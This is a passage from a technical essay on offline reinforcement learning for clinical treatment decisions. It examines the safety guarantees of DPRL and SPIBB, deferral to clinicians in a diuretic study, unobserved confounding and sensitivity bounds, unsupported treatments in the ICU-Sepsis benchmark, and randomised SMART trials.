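DPRL does not always leave most decisions to the clinician. If every treatment in a state is common, at least one of them must be average or better (apart from the effect of repeat visits to the state), so the algorithm gives advice even if the treatments hardly differ. If the diuretic hospital's decisions were spread evenly, at about 1,984 per state-treatment pair, DPRL with N_min set to 1,000 would give advice in all 60 states.

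### A possible loss of 0.71

With probability at least 1 − δ, DPRL's policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( ln(C / δ) / N_min )

where C is the number of state-treatment pairs with at least N_min records. For the diuretic hospital, with N_min at 1,000, δ at 0.05 and C at its maximum of 120, the square root is 0.088 and the possible loss is 8 × 0.088, or about 0.71. The first term of SPIBB's bound was about 10, or 4.7 in the refined version. (The last line of the DPRL proof has 2N_min in place of N_min, which would give 0.50, but the steps before it support only the larger figure.)

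Most of the improvement comes from having less to estimate, because DPRL's guarantee needs only average outcomes, while SPIBB has to estimate how likely each treatment is to lead to each of the 60 states. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, in the version published in May 2025, stresses that the guarantee depends on the number of frequent pairs, C, instead of the size of the whole problem. That dependence matters little for this hospital because C is inside a logarithm, so reducing it from 120 to 10 would lower the possible loss only from 0.71 to 0.58.

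A loss of 0.71 would cut survival from 85% to 14%, so the guarantee is still far too weak. Limiting the loss to one percentage point would take about five million separate patients for each recommended treatment in each state. The proof uses one outcome per patient for each combination of treatment and state, so someone who gets the diuretic in the same state on four days counts once.

However, the factor of 8 assumes that the system gives advice every day. In the proof, only days with advice can add to the loss, so giving advice less often lowers the possible loss. If the system gave advice on 5% of days, the same calculation would limit the loss to 3.5 percentage points. The records alone cannot confirm that the 5% would hold under the new policy, because that policy may lead patients to decision points more often than in the past. The hospital could instead limit the system to one recommendation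 per stay, which would limit the loss to 8.8 points but leave later opportunities to improve treatment unused.

### Grid worlds and low blood pressure

Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a grid of 100 cells. The data came from a "careless expert" who moves optimally except in a few cells, where it picks the worst move 90% of the time. They generated 500 random datasets and measured the average result in the worst 5% of runs. SPIBB did worse on this measure with an estimated behaviour policy than with the true one. DPRL did better than SPIBB without access to the true policy.

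The test suits DPRL well because nearly all the possible improvement is in a few cells. Sharma and colleagues also chose N_min = 20 after trying six values in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. In Simão and colleagues' random problems, SPIBB's worst runs with 100 or more trajectories were about as good using an estimated baseline as using the true one. The size of DPRL's advantage therefore probably depends on the problem.

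In another simulated problem, a good action can lead to any of many states, each rarely visited, and most of them turn out well. A method that penalises uncertainty about each later state avoids the action, even though the data contain many examples of it. DPRL averages the outcomes of these examples, so it can identify the action as good. A drug whose effects vary widely between patients could present the same difficulty.

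A test on medical data used intensive care patients with at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The algorithm trained on 500 stays and had 16 possible treatments, combining four levels of fluid with four of vasopressor. Because the measurements were continuous, it compared each patient with similar past patients instead of sorting everyone into fixed states. With N_min at 50, it deferred to the clinician more than 95% of the time and was the only method tested whose estimated value was higher than the doctors'.

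At that threshold the guarantee is very weak. The error allowance for a single recommendation is at least 17% of the largest possible value. Stays averaged 58 decisions, so making recommendations for even 5% of them means about three per stay. The theorem also subtracts a term for differences in value between a patient and their neighbours, and the hospital would have to assume how large those differences are.

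*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical test to decide when to depart from the doctors' usual treatment. The method draws many models of the environment that are plausible given the data. It uses half of them to choose the best treatment by vote, and the other half to estimate the probability that this treatment is no better than the usual one. The policy changes the treatment only if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%. Otherwise it gives the most common treatment, so the method requires identifying that treatment but not estimating the exact probability that doctors choose it.

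On 12,991 sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the learned policy hardly departed from the doctors' usual treatments. This caution was reasonable, because with 1,000 states and 25 treatments, the training data averaged about four decisions per state-treatment pair. But the 5% level applies to each decision separately and does not limit the chance that the whole policy is worse than current practice. Sonabend-W and colleagues' theorem compares their policy with the one the same procedure would choose if it knew the true environment, not with the doctors' policy.

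### Deferring makes evaluation easier

DPRL can learn a policy without π_b, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the policy requires either π_b or a silent trial, in which the system records its advice without showing it to doctors. They expected their estimates of π_b for the low blood pressure data to be imperfect for some patients.

Deferring limits the harm from errors in estimating the doctors' policy. On a day when the system defers, the new policy gives the recorded treatment the same probability as the doctors' policy does, so that day multiplies the importance weight by 1, whatever the probability is. If each estimated probability is 0.4 when the true value is 0.5, a patient's weight is about six times too large after eight days of advice but only 1.6 times too large after two.

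Suppose the diuretic hospital's new policy gives advice on two of the eight days, doctors already agree with it 80% of the time on those days, and 90% of patients would survive under it. If the hospital knows the doctors' probabilities, the 95% lower bound on survival is about 89%, compared with 86% for a policy that gives advice every day. If it has to use the highest probability of agreement consistent with its data, 82.1%, the expected estimate falls from 90% to 85.5%, compared with 73% when the policy gives advice on all eight days. But 85.5% is too close to the doctors' 85% to show an improvement once the hospital subtracts a margin for chance.

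### A diuretic policy that contradicts doctors in two states

The size of the diuretic hospital in these examples comes from *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Doctors vary considerably in when they start and stop loop diuretics. Lee, Tang and colleagues learned a policy that decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether a patient should get one. They used 36,570 University of Michigan hospitalisations of patients who needed extra oxygen in their first 24 hours. They learned the policy from the 29,765 hospitalisations between 2015 and 2018 and tested it on the 6,805 in 2019.

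A neural network and a clustering algorithm used 243 features to assign each patient-day to one of 60 states. In 36 of them, neither treatment seemed to make much difference to the outcome, and the policy deferred. DPRL defers when data is scarce, but all of these states had plenty. In 22 states the policy recommended what most doctors did, and in two it recommended the opposite. Doctors had given diuretics to about a third of the patients in those two states, while the policy always recommended them. The patients were somewhat older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest could explain the doctors' hesitation. But they also had signs of fluid overload, so a diuretic might still have helped.

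The policy would still change treatment in the 22 majority states, where it gives every patient the treatment doctors chose most often. In the 2019 data, it differed from the recorded treatment in 3,858 of the 21,759 decisions on which it gave advice. Half of these differences were in the two states where it contradicted most doctors, and half were in the 22 majority states. The policy would have changed about 7% of all decisions.

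| Patients in the 2019 test data | Estimated mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, learned policy | Reduction (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 hospitalisations | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 points (0.0 to 1.1) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 that included one of the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

Both reductions correspond to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the smaller group. The effective sample size is 550. At 2.2% mortality, that many patients include only about 12 deaths, so a few misjudged weights could change the result noticeably, although Lee and colleagues regard the sample size as a sign of high confidence.

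The estimate for the smaller group is also hard to interpret. Whether a patient reached one of the two states depended partly on earlier treatment. The new policy would change some of that treatment, so a slightly different group of patients would reach those states. The estimate for all patients avoids this problem, but its 95% interval just includes zero.

Deferring was essential to getting an estimate. When Lee and colleagues removed the option to defer, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. The choice of states also affected the results. With one fixed set of states and a single training-validation split, the worst policy their procedure could produce had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%.

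### What a match between 6.2% and 6.2% can show

Lee and colleagues estimated the doctors' policy by counting how often doctors gave diuretics in each state. To check this estimate, they estimated mortality under the policy in the 2019 data and got 6.2%, the same as the actual rate. They took the match as a sign that the states accurately captured the doctors' behaviour.

The match was probably guaranteed. The study reports an effective sample size of 6,805 for the doctors' policy, equal to the number of hospitalisations, which requires every weight to be equal. Equal weights arise when the analyst divides the estimated policy's probabilities by themselves. The weighted estimate is then the average recorded outcome whatever the probabilities are, so a model that gave every patient a 50% chance of getting a diuretic would also have produced 6.2%.

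The change in mortality over time supports the same conclusion. Mortality was 5.2% in 2015–2018, so a simulation of the doctors' policy learned from those years would probably have predicted a rate closer to 5.2% than to 6.2%. Comparing each state's estimated diuretic rate with the rate in 2019 would be a check that could have failed. Raghu and colleagues' experiment, which predicted one group's outcomes from another group treated differently, would be a harder test.

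### Recommending the most common treatment

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposes policies that stay close to what doctors already do. It models the doctors' choices with decision trees, keeps the k most common treatments for each patient, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 1, every patient gets the treatment doctors choose most often for similar patients. An analyst then needs to know which treatment is most common, but not whether doctors choose it 60% or 70% of the time. A variant picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome among similar patients.

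They tested these policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, repeating the analysis on 50 random splits of the data. The arthritis score measures how far disease activity is below a threshold, and the sepsis score runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival. The table gives average estimates on the test data.

| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample size | Sepsis score | Effective sample size |
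|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3 | 86.0 | 14 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Picking treatments at random has the highest sepsis score, but its effective sample size is only 1.6. The high scores for Q-learning and for choosing by outcome also depend on very few patients. The score for choosing the most common treatment depends on more patients, but its advantage in sepsis is only 2.5 points on a 200-point scale, or 1.25 percentage points of survival. Half of the 50 estimates fell outside the range 66.8 to 82.9, so the data do not show an improvement.

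The arthritis result is more convincing. Half of the estimates for the most common treatment were between 0.4 and 0.8, well above the range for current practice. However, the test sets overlap, so the spread of the estimates understates the uncertainty. Patients also tend to stay on a drug that works, so those whose treatment matched the policy throughout may have been doing well anyway. The model takes recorded disease activity into account, but that may not remove all of this bias.

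Matsson and colleagues do not claim that such policies are guaranteed to beat current practice. The most common treatment is a sensible choice if doctors differ only by habit. But if a minority of patients get another treatment for a reason missing from the records, giving everyone the majority treatment would harm some of those patients. Deferring would let the doctor act on that reason.

### When doctors see the advice

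DPRL's guarantee assumes that whenever the system defers, doctors treat patients as they did in the records. In the low blood pressure data the system defers on more than 95% of decisions, so even slight changes in the doctors' behaviour could outweigh the effect of its advice. If the diuretic system deferred on six of eight days, and changes in the doctors' choices on each of those days lowered survival by half a percentage point, three more patients in every hundred would die.

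Doctors might change their behaviour because they take "defer" to mean that a patient is in no danger, or because they apply the advice for one patient to others who seem similar. Lee and colleagues hope that giving advice less often will reduce alert fatigue, in which doctors ignore alerts because so many are irrelevant. If it does, doctors may also pay more attention to each recommendation, including the wrong ones.

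Clinicians may also reject the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients received. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. With a less prescriptive type of advice, physicians chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time.

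These physicians did not follow the AI's policy, but presumably did not act exactly as they would have without it either. If doctors ignore DPRL's advice at random, the guarantee still holds, because each ignored recommendation leaves current practice in place. If they choose which advice to follow, a guarantee that assumes they always follow the policy does not apply. The result can then be better than the policy's, as it was in the experiment, or worse.

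None of this shows what doctors do when a system defers to them. The AI Clinician suggests doses for every four-hour block, so experiments with its advice, such as the 24 patient scenarios in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, do not test how doctors respond to deferral. A silent trial cannot test this either, because the doctors never see the system's output.

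A bedside simulation could provide some evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluid and vasopressors for the next hour, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. Researchers could replace some recommendations with "defer" and compare the prescriptions with those of doctors who have no system. They would need many participants to detect small changes, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another physical simulation, had 38.

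Once a system is in use, a hospital can compare treatment rates in the deferred states with the rates in its old records. With 4,000 decisions before and 4,000 after, a rise in diuretic use from 35% to 38% would be clearly detectable. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence that doctors' decisions have stayed the same, because they could be giving the drug just as often but to different patients.

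## Unrecorded reasons and rarely given treatments

A hospital could approve a harmful policy even if it knew exactly how often its doctors give each treatment in each recorded state. That knowledge would give it the right denominators for its importance weights and the right baseline for SPIBB to copy. But its doctors may have acted on information that the chart omits, or may never have given the treatment that the new policy recommends, and more records of the same kind would not solve either problem.

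### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In one recorded state, half of the patients look worse at the bedside than the rest, but the chart doesn't show which ones. Doctors give a drug mainly to those who look worse. The drug raises survival in both groups.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look worse (half) | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Look better (half) | 20% | 95% | 90% |
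| Everyone, if all got the same treatment | | 77.5% | 70% |
| Everyone, as it appears in the records | 50% | 67% | 82% |

Giving the drug to everyone would save 7.5 more patients per hundred than giving it to nobody. In the records, withholding it appears to save 15 more per hundred, because 80% of treated patients looked worse, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

Knowing the doctors' policy doesn't help. The doctors give the drug to exactly 50% of patients in this state, and importance weighting with that 50% gives an estimated survival rate of 82% without the drug. Under current practice 74.5% survive, so never giving the drug appears 7.5 points better but is actually 4.5 points worse. Giving and withholding the drug are both common, so SPIBB would switch to never giving it. DPRL deferred to the clinician in the example of doctors A and B, but here it would recommend withholding the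 drug, because the 82% estimate is above the state's average.

With records of 40 patients, the 95% confidence interval for survival without the drug runs from about 65% to 99%, which includes the true 70%. With 400 patients it is 77% to 87%, and with 40,000 it is 81.5% to 82.5%. Adding records narrows the interval around 82%, so the two larger samples exclude the true rate.

### Limiting what hidden information can do

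How a patient looks is an unobserved confounder here, because it influences both treatment and outcome but is missing from the recorded state. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strongly such factors affect treatment, then calculates every result that is still possible. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits the shift in the odds of treatment:

1/Γ ≤ [ π_b(a | s, u) / (1 − π_b(a | s, u)) ] ÷ [ π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s)) ] ≤ Γ

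where u is the hidden information and Γ (gamma) is at least 1. If Γ is 1, hidden information has no influence on treatment. In the example, the odds of getting the drug are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for patients who look worse and 1 to 4 for those who look better, so Γ is 4.

The limit on the odds also limits how wrong the importance weights can be. A patient's correct weight is the calculated weight multiplied by π_b(a | s)/π_b(a | s, u), which lies between π_b + (1 − π_b)/Γ and π_b + Γ(1 − π_b), where π_b means π_b(a | s). These corrections average 1 among patients who got the same treatment. With Γ = 2 and a treatment rate of 50%, they range from 0.75 to 1.5. Of the untreated patients, 18% died. If the largest correction applies to all of those deaths, 27% of patients would die without the drug, so survival could be as low as 73%.

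| Γ | Survival if nobody gets the drug | Survival if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 78–85% | 59–73% |
| 2 | 73–87% | 51–75% |
| 4 | 55–89% | 42–79% |
| No limit | 41–91% | 34–84% |

The true rates are 70% and 77.5%. At Γ = 4, each policy's range includes its true rate, but the ranges overlap so much that the hospital can't tell which policy is better. At Γ = 2, neither range includes the true rate. A hospital that assumed a Γ of 1.5 would approve the harmful policy, because even the lowest survival rate in its range is above the 74.5% of current practice.

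*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends acting on a policy only when the lower bound on its value exceeds a threshold. The safety of this rule depends on the choice of Γ, the assumed limit on how much hidden factors shift the treatment odds, which cannot be determined from the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, suggest comparing hidden factors with recorded ones by leaving out one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the estimated treatment odds shift. In sepsis data from MIMIC-III, the 90th percentile of these shifts was a factor of 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48.

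With such figures, a doctor can judge whether any hidden factor is likely to matter more than, say, blood pressure. This was difficult with the sepsis data because preprocessing had turned the measurements into features without a direct clinical meaning. The method can also make hidden factors look weaker than they are. Leaving out one recorded variable changes little if others carry the same information, but the chart may contain nothing that reflects a doctor's impression of a patient.

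### One confounded decision or eight

Hidden information does more damage when it influences every decision. Suppose the diuretic hospital had unlimited records, its doctors agreed with a new policy 80% of the time each day, and 90% of the patients whose treatment matched the policy on all eight days survived. The new policy's lower bound stays above the 85% it has to beat as long as no patient's correction exceeds 1.5.

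If hidden information influenced only one of the eight decisions, the conclusion would hold up to Γ = 3.5. If it influenced all eight in the same direction, the corrections would multiply together, and the conclusion would hold only up to Γ = 1.26. In that case, the conclusion would no longer hold if doctors agreed with the policy 76% of the time for patients who would die under it and slightly more than 80% of the time for the rest.

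*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) uses a treatment that has no effect to illustrate the problem. Half of the patients will have a good outcome whatever their doctors do, but doctors are more likely to treat those patients at each decision. The paper's Γ compares the odds of treatment for two patients with different hidden information, so it is roughly the square of the marginal Γ. At Γ = 2, doctors treat the two groups 59% and 41% of the time. After eight decisions, 94% of the patients who were treated every time have a good outcome, compared with 6% of those who were never treated. Even with unlimited data, an evaluation would give these percentages as the values of always treating and never treating, although both values are 50%.

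To get useful bounds, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information influences only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often affect this decision. For instance, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that after that decision, the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

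The assumption is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics. It is much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly after looking at the patient. Doctors also often depart from sepsis protocols.

A simple lower bound divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This is too pessimistic, because hidden information cannot make all patients' results misleading in the same direction. Namkoong and colleagues therefore require the correction factors to average 1. They then find the worst case by fitting a regression that penalises predictions Γ times as heavily for being above the actual return as for being below it.

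One test of the method used a sepsis simulator with four vital signs, a diabetes indicator and up to five decisions about antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The test compared a policy that always started with antibiotics with one that never did, and both acted optimally afterwards. Starting with antibiotics was better, but the simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients who were going to improve anyway, so ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit.

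With a true Γ of 2, the new bounds still showed that starting with antibiotics was better, while the simple bounds could not. With a true Γ of 5, the conclusion held for Γ up to 5.6 under the new bounds and up to 1.75 under the simple ones. A Γ of 5.6 is about 2.4 on the marginal scale.

The bounds can also prevent a wrong choice. In a second simulation about speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary evaluation rated the worse of two policies higher. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that hidden information alone could explain that policy's apparent advantage. But Namkoong and colleagues report that beyond ten decisions, too few patients receive the treatments that the new policy recommends. The AI Clinician's records cover up to 18 decisions per patient.

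### Bounds for confounding at every step

Later methods allow hidden information to influence every decision, but restrict how it can persist. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derive the tightest possible bounds on a policy's long-run average reward. They assume "memoryless" confounding, which roughly means that past treatments do not affect the hidden factors. They warn that without some such restriction, an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative". Their setting is a process that continues forever, unlike a hospital stay.

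*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) covers finite-horizon processes and assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. The recorded states then still form an MDP, and only its transition probabilities are uncertain. The method works backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the worst transition probabilities that Γ allows.

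Bruns-Smith compared these bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues in a setting where hidden information influenced only the first decision. In a small version of the task with a weak car on a hill, the old policy scored −18.2 and the new one −15.7. Bruns-Smith's method gave the new policy a lower bound of −16.0, high enough to show that it improved on the old one. Namkoong and colleagues' method gave −64.5, which was too low to show this.

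Most of this difference comes from the assumption about whether unrecorded factors persist over time. Bruns-Smith says that the stronger assumption, that they don't persist, is not reasonable in medicine. A chronic illness missing from the chart, for example, doesn't change between one treatment decision and the next.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou weaken the assumption by allowing hidden factors to persist, but only in ways that the recorded state reflects. A patient's momentary distress could meet this condition, but frailty would meet it only if the chart contained enough information to reveal it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou name socio-economic status as a typical violation, whereas Kallus and Zhou had listed it among the confounders that their condition allows.

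This weaker assumption is partly testable. If earlier records improve predictions of a patient's next state, the current state doesn't contain everything that persists. In the MIMIC-III sepsis data, adding the previous step improved predictions at 13 of 17 time points, and adding a second earlier step improved them at 8 of 16. Bruns-Smith and Zhou therefore included both earlier steps. They found no clear gain from a third, but they note that this doesn't prove the assumption holds.

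Bruns-Smith and Zhou also learn policies by choosing the treatment with the best worst-case result. In the sepsis data, the recommendations shifted from fluids towards vasopressors as Γ increased. They see this shift as consistent with clinical studies that warn against excessive fluid, but do not present it as a medical analysis.

A policy with the best worst case is guaranteed to be safe only if its worst-case value exceeds what the doctors achieve. In one simulation, with a hidden factor that usually persisted, ordinary learning always chose an aggressive treatment and scored −2.3. The cautious method reduced the harm, scoring −1.6 at best, but still did worse than the doctors' own policy, which scores about −1.1 based on the simulation's definition.

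*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists alternatives to such bounds, including instrumental variables, which influence treatment but affect the outcome only through it. These alternatives can give a single estimate instead of a range, but they also rely on assumptions about hidden factors.

### An improvement that disappeared

A new policy can also look better because the evaluation handles recorded information badly. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026; not the Rhee of the SEP-1 study) examined drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The data covered 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals, with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

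Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, though not every combination, and found no evidence that any family beat the doctors on a common reward. The main analysis used one of them, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the following differences between the learned policy and the doctors' policy, where 0.167 corresponds to one point on the disability scale.

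| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability relative to prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and deterioration relative to prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

With the early deterioration penalty, the improvement had a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee also checked for unobserved confounding by calculating the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result. The E-value was 18, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong factor could explain it.

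Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After Rhee corrected the deterioration penalty in the same way, the estimated improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. With disability measured after one year, the estimate fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

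Patients who were sicker at admission got different treatments and had worse outcomes, so a reward based on the raw outcome largely reflects how sick they were. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding". The E-value cannot detect it because the E-value concerns hidden factors.

But subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's condition at admission changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so a correct evaluation would show the same difference between the new policy and the doctors' policy as before. The difference fell, which suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was in the data.

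Other explanations are possible, because the corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, and each reward produced a different policy. The results were also unstable. Correcting only the disability part of the reward moved the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and correcting the deterioration part too raised it to +0.0025.

The E-value of 18 is also less impressive than it looks, because Rhee calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error. That ratio generally grows with the number of patients, so a larger registry could produce a higher E-value for the same small effect. Even the best estimate with the three-month outcome, +0.0101, is only 6% of a point on the disability scale.

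Rhee estimates that the correction may have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but adding that back would still leave a very small effect. A separate analysis of recurrent strokes found no significant difference between treatments. The registry therefore provides little reason to think the learned policy would help patients.

### Treatments with no records

If doctors never give a treatment to a certain kind of patient, ten million charts provide no more information about its effect on those patients than ten thousand. Researchers call this a lack of support. Larger datasets do help when doctors give a treatment rarely. If they choose it in one decision out of a thousand, a hospital needs records of about 200,000 such decisions to see it 200 times.

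Counting treatments can also miss a lack of support. In the bedside example, suppose doctors gave the drug to every patient who looked worse and to nobody who looked better. The records would show each treatment half of the time in that state, so with enough records both would pass any minimum count. But the records would contain no untreated patients who looked worse and no treated patients who looked better. Survival without the drug could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

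When researchers build a simulator from medical records, they have to decide what happens after treatments with too few records. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned MIMIC-III records into a fixed MDP for benchmarking learning algorithms. They warn against using it to guide medical practice. Version 2 has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 state-treatment pairs, but only 2,238 of these meet the benchmark's requirement of more than 20 records.

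For the other 15,587 pairs, about 87%, the benchmark by default uses the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. It also offers a setting in which every unsupported treatment leads to death. Choudhary and colleagues consider these deaths artificial and the treatments inadmissible, but learning algorithms and the doctors sometimes choose them.

### The doctors score 0.782 or 0.416

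Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, showed how much this choice matters. With survival counted as 1 and death as 0, the doctors' policy and random treatment choices score almost the same under the averaging rule (0.782 and 0.780) but far apart under the death rule (0.416 and 0.008).

The death rule gives a lower bound on a policy's value because no outcome can be worse than certain death. The upper bound comes from assuming that every patient who receives an unsupported treatment survives. It equals the lower bound plus the probability that a patient receives at least one such treatment.

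| Policy | Chance of an unsupported treatment | Value under the death rule | Value under the averaging rule | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without unsupported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, all treatments | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

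The BCQ algorithm favours treatments common in the data, but the third line shows that it can still choose unsupported ones unless researchers forbid them.

Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another only if the first policy's lower bound is above the second's upper bound. They created 50 policies from each of 50 simulated datasets and compared them in pairs. Among the pairs in which at least one policy could choose an unsupported treatment, they could certify a better policy in only 6.6% without a further assumption.

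Assuming "no hidden benefit" raised the share to 46.3%. This assumption means that taking an unsupported treatment once and then following the policy is no better than taking the average well-recorded treatment instead. The value under the averaging rule is then the upper bound. Allowing even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the share to 24.9%. For BCQ with all treatments, that tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival.

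The best policy scores 0.875, but the doctors' score could be as high as 0.892, so one cannot certify that any policy beats the doctors without assuming that the doctors' rare choices had no special benefit. That assumption is doubtful, because doctors may reserve an unusual treatment for patients who need it, for reasons not recorded in the chart.

However, the doctors' survival rate is uncertain because the benchmark discards the outcomes of rare treatments. A hospital with the original records can count how many of its patients survived. If the doctors' real survival rate were 78%, a new policy would only need a lower bound on survival above 78%, and several policies without unsupported treatments have one in the benchmark. The hospital would still have to show that the benchmark's transition probabilities are right.

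Alif and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for each policy, its chance of choosing an unsupported treatment, and the highest value possible without the assumption. For comparisons that depend on "no hidden benefit", they also recommend reporting how much hidden benefit would overturn the result.

Alif and colleagues tested their approach on the sepsis simulator that Namkoong and colleagues had used, where they could calculate every policy's true value. With the true transition probabilities for well-recorded treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons they certified under "no hidden benefit" was wrong. With probabilities estimated from simulated patients, 10.6% were wrong. Dropping the assumption did not help, as 13.7% of the comparisons certified without it were wrong. Most of the mistakes came from errors in the estimated probabilities. When they added 95% confidence sets for the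 transition probabilities, the resulting intervals spanned at least 94% of the possible range of values, and they could not certify any comparison.

They also removed diabetes from the recorded state, although the simulated doctors still used it. The share of certified comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%.

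## Obtaining the missing policy information

Old charts cannot show why a doctor chose one treatment over another, but a hospital can change what it records in future. It can randomise some treatments and record the probabilities, store what a computerised protocol recommended, or ask doctors what they would expect from a treatment they did not choose. It can also test a learned policy directly on patients, which does not require knowing the doctors' policy.

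### Trials that randomise more than once

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) assigns treatments at random at two or more points in a patient's care. *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2026) describes the usual two-stage design. Researchers first randomise everyone, often with equal probabilities. They then use a rule fixed in advance to sort patients into responders and non-responders, and re-randomise either everyone or only one of the two groups.

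In a randomised trial, the protocol sets every treatment probability, so the importance weights are exact. In *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (2026), a patient randomised once has a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of the assigned treatment. A patient randomised twice has a weight of 1/(pq), where q is the probability of the second assigned treatment. If both probabilities are 1/2, the weights are 2 and 4.

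Randomisation also prevents bias from hidden information, which knowing π_b in ordinary records does not. *Cost Effectiveness Analyses for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2025) notes that the chance element in the assignments is, by design, independent of all other unobserved factors. In the earlier example, half of the patients looked worse at the bedside. If coin tosses had decided who got the drug, the records would show the true survival rates, 77.5% with it and 70% without it, even though the chart still omits how the patients looked.

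Reinforcement learning on such data works backwards from the last decision. Suppose 2,000 patients with sepsis get restrictive or liberal fluids on the first day and a vasopressor or none on the second, with each decision made by coin toss. About 500 patients follow each of the four sequences.

| First day | Second day | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive fluids | Vasopressor | 86% |
| Restrictive fluids | None | 80% |
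| Liberal fluids | Vasopressor | 82% |
| Liberal fluids | None | 83% |

The vasopressor helps after restrictive fluids but not after liberal ones. If each fluid strategy is followed by its better second treatment, survival is 86% after restrictive fluids and 83% after liberal fluids, so the learned policy is restrictive fluids followed by a vasopressor. Averaged over the second-day treatments, the two fluid strategies have almost the same survival (83% and 82.5%). However, each rate in the table has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a trial would need about 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 86% and 83%.

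The number of patients needed grows quickly with the number of randomised decisions. If a coin decided the treatment on each of eight days, only one patient in 256 would match any given policy throughout, and it would take 128,000 patients to find 500 who did. So it makes sense to randomise only a few important decisions.

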